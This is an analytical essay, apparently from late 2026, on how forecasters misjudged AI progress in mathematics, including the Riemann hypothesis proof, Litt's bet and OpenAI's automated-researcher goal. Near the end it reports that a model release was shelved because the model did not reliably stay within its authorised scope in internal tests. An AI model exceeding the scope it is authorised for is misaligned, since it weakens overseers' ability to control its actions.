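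The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get an AI to do it within a year. This definition set no limit on cost and did not require anything to be published, so it should have produced earlier dates than a question about a finished paper. Three years later, OpenAI has announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the respondents' forecasts for mathematics look far too cautious.

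The surveys also measured how much wording affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2047. When they asked others about every *occupation*, it was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The format of the answer also had a large effect. People who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away. An effect that large could easily move a forecast from one side of 2030 to the other.

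A smaller survey in 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, covered the pace of AI progress but not research papers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute, a combined measure of computing and better algorithms, as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

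The participants then had to suppose that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, nearly closing the gap. Success on day-long research tasks would have been much less informative, because many participants already expected it by 2027. With 18 people, these numbers are uncertain, but both groups seem to regard long, open-ended projects as better evidence than short tests with clear scores.

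### Litt's record

After AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Litt as saying that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Litt expected trouble with long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but said some of these problems might soon go away. The proof came sixteen months later, with a human guiding the work.

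In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt put the models at "about the level of a contest problem" (Alberto, 2026). He said that they couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, but thought that high-quality mathematics might follow once they could do software projects of that length.

The assessment of current models was out of date almost immediately. The First Proof results came in February, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Litt's conclusion that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". The unit distance disproof followed in May. The link to six-month projects was a more interesting mistake, because the model found a fairly short argument that people had overlooked rather than doing six months of human-style work.

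Litt's February statement was much better. He expected to lose the bet and admitted on Marginal Revolution that he had misjudged "existing models, let alone near-future models". The forecast can't be formally scored until the bet is resolved, but he conceded in August. At that point he expected an AI to produce an Annals-level number theory paper before long, and OpenAI's October theorem about the zeros of the zeta function may already meet that description.

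### Dates for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis allows a cleaner test, because people had predicted when it would be proved and a proof appeared on 20 November 2026. Most of the forecasts below come from a collection by thezvi, and the August one is Alberto's.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Expected proof |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Schwartz, in an even-odds bet with Litt | December 2024 | By the end of 2026 |
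| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | 2040s |
| Alberto | August 2026 | 2027 |
| Terence Tao | October 2026 | "Maybe 2050" |
| Metaculus forecasters | November 2026, just before the proof | About 2035 |
| Claude | Shortly before the announcement | 0.05% chance within 40 days |

According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao thought that a proof would take people and machines working together with a new kind of AI and new mathematics. Claude's answer was even further off than it looks. If a proof is equally likely on every day and the median wait is T days, the chance of seeing one within 40 days is

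1 − 2^(−40/T).

The Metaculus date implies a wait of about nine years, which gives a probability of 0.8%. Claude's estimate of 0.05% corresponds to a median wait of about 150 years, and Claude rated any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Its answer also did not account for the possibility that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

One post from July 2026 named 21 November, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof. But the same post has Gödel's theorem being disproved the following February, so it is probably a joke.

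### What the errors have in common

Nearly all these forecasts gave dates that were too late, often because people assumed a current weakness would last. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard thought AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. That may have been true, but Lean rejects such filler, so a model working in Lean can find and replace it. The Riemann proof came four months later. In August Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". This may still be true of a mathematician's job as a whole, but it was a poor guide to which theorems AI would help to prove that autumn.

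Another common error was to assume that AI would need whatever a human would need. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that a proof requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof probably does contain such a connection. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks for it, although it was natural to infer that decades of theory would have to come first.

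Some people also failed to extrapolate from past trends. Before the bet with Litt, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett bet on longer AI timelines. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the pair wrote that his timelines had been too long and that past trends already implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

The pattern partly reflects selection, since people enjoy collecting sceptics' failed predictions, especially in a year like 2026. Earlier AI researchers were sometimes too optimistic. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with a 2016 survey, 15 had forecasts that moved later. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the implied probability on real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%.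 thezvi thinks this was an overreaction, but that 5% was too low.

Forecasts about machine learning research were more accurate. Before the shadow evaluations, the project's co-authors misjudged how well the agents would do at engineering, but not at research. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), their median forecasts were a 30% chance that a paper would score at least a weak accept and a 60% chance that the agents would produce minor findings of interest to the original authors. Both were on the right side of 50%. This suggests people have underestimated AI most on well-defined technical work, rather than on research as a whole.

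### The argument from mathematics to other fields

People who expect the other sciences to follow mathematics usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Models improve fastest at work whose results a program can check.
2. Researchers can build such checks for other fields.
3. Models can learn the remaining skills in other ways, or do without them.
4. So AI will match the best human research in other fields soon after it does so in mathematics.

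The journalist Kevin Roose holds a view close to the conclusion. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reproduces an August post in which he wrote that almost nobody was allowing for models to "keep plowing through every discipline the way they’re plowing through math".

#### Whether checking explains the progress

Alberto argues that AI succeeded in mathematics first because mathematical answers are easy to verify. A developer can reward a model for correct answers and repeat this on a huge scale. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes more generally that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

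The computer scientist Cal Newport objected in a May email, which Marcus published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. He compared AI companies to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because their most impressive results come from the few areas that suit the technology. His objection barely conflicts with the claim about checking, since he agrees that models do best in suitable areas but doubts that there are many more of them.

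A stronger objection is that mathematics is convenient for AI in several ways. Its literature is written down, a researcher needs no equipment, and a finished proof is just text. Any of these could explain some of the progress. Still, evidence from machine learning supports the emphasis on checking. Machine learning is almost as convenient in other respects, but agents there do best when people give them a score to improve.

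#### Whether other fields can have such checks

Yudkowsky uses AI research as his example because developers can test whether a new model is better than the last. In other fields, the checks would be slower and less reliable.

At the three minutes or so that one checker needed for the Riemann proof, a single computer could return about 175,000 verdicts a year, compared with four from an experiment that takes three months. Errors matter too. Suppose that 1% of an agent's candidate findings are true, and that a check passes all of these along with a share f of the false ones. The share of passing findings that are true is then

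0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99f).

With Lean, f is practically zero and 100% of the passing findings are true. If f is 1%, only about half are true, and if f is 5%, only 17% are. A model trained using a check with an f of 5% would earn most of its rewards for false findings.

Simulations are a possible answer, since a computer can run them quickly. In a newsletter, Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, described a test in which agents had to work with a physics simulator that might have a hidden flaw, such as ignoring the heat that escapes through the sides of a sample. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. This is encouraging, because the strongest models noticed that the simulator was wrong and worked out where they could trust it. But the people who built the test knew what the flaw was. In new science nobody knows this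 in advance, and finding out usually requires laboratory experiments.

#### Whether models need the remaining skills

Litt wrote in February that he doubted any part of mathematical research was mystical or inherently inaccessible to models. He later added that models can use other strengths to make up for the skills they lack.

Alberto collects several statements on the other side. A Google DeepMind researcher claims in a position paper that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap from observation to new axioms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said today's systems were nowhere near general intelligence, however many Erdős problems they solved. Even Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures".

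All three statements predate the Riemann proof, but the proof doesn't clearly refute them, because Alpöge supplied the combination of ideas that Claude started from. But the bet doesn't require new branches of mathematics. Most excellent papers in any field answer a question that others already understand, and a model could write many of them without making the kind of leap that the DeepMind paper describes.

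The more serious difficulty for other fields is that models make up for missing skills mainly with their enormous knowledge of the literature. This works best where the literature contains the useful knowledge. Alberto points out that a person can read a hundred manuals on using a screwdriver and still have to learn the right pressure by hand. Laboratory work involves a lot of this kind of knowledge.

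### AI research and OpenAI's 2028 target

One trader on Besiroglu's market argued that a win for AI would basically mean a singularity was under way. At the bet's price, $400 million would buy a hundred times the yearly output of Annals, which the trader thought would be worth more than a year of all human mathematics. A company could spend similar sums on AI research, where the trader expected AI to become superhuman before it did in pure mathematics. So far, mathematics seems to be coming first, at least for open-ended questions.

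OpenAI nevertheless aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The intern works by OpenAI's own measurements, but Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

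OpenAI's target shows what the company is trying to do, but is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with no reason to sound confident. It covers work inside OpenAI and sets no outside judge or cost limit. OpenAI could meet it without producing a single paper as good as the best papers of a given year.

### Ability by 2030 and proof of it by 2030

A model may be able to write such a paper well before anyone has shown that it can. If showing this takes L years, a model must have the ability by 2030 − L for it to be shown by 2030. For example, if it takes 18 months, a model must be good enough by the middle of 2028 for the evidence to be complete by the end of 2029.

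The Riemann proof shows how much the lag depends on what people accept as proof. Its formal check took a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before considering an award. If a journal published a readable version early in 2028, the institute could not consider the prize before early 2030. Its president told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

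Litt can rule on the bet without waiting for a journal, but he needs papers to read and some way of knowing how the AI produced them. The probability of a public demonstration by 2030 should therefore be somewhat lower than the probability that AI has the ability by then, and the probability of a paper published after ordinary refereeing should be lower still.

Pauses could widen this gap. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models and, according to Reuters, shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The delays so far have been short. By early December GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. But OpenAI's October manuscripts came from an unreleased model, so a company can announce results during a pause in releases, when outsiders can't run the model to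 check its autonomy, success rate or cost.

A long pause in *training*, by contrast, would delay the ability itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has now published a second essay calling on the industry to pace its progress, with a five-part proposal for legislation. Most of the forecasts above give a single date or probability, with no separate estimate for a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies.
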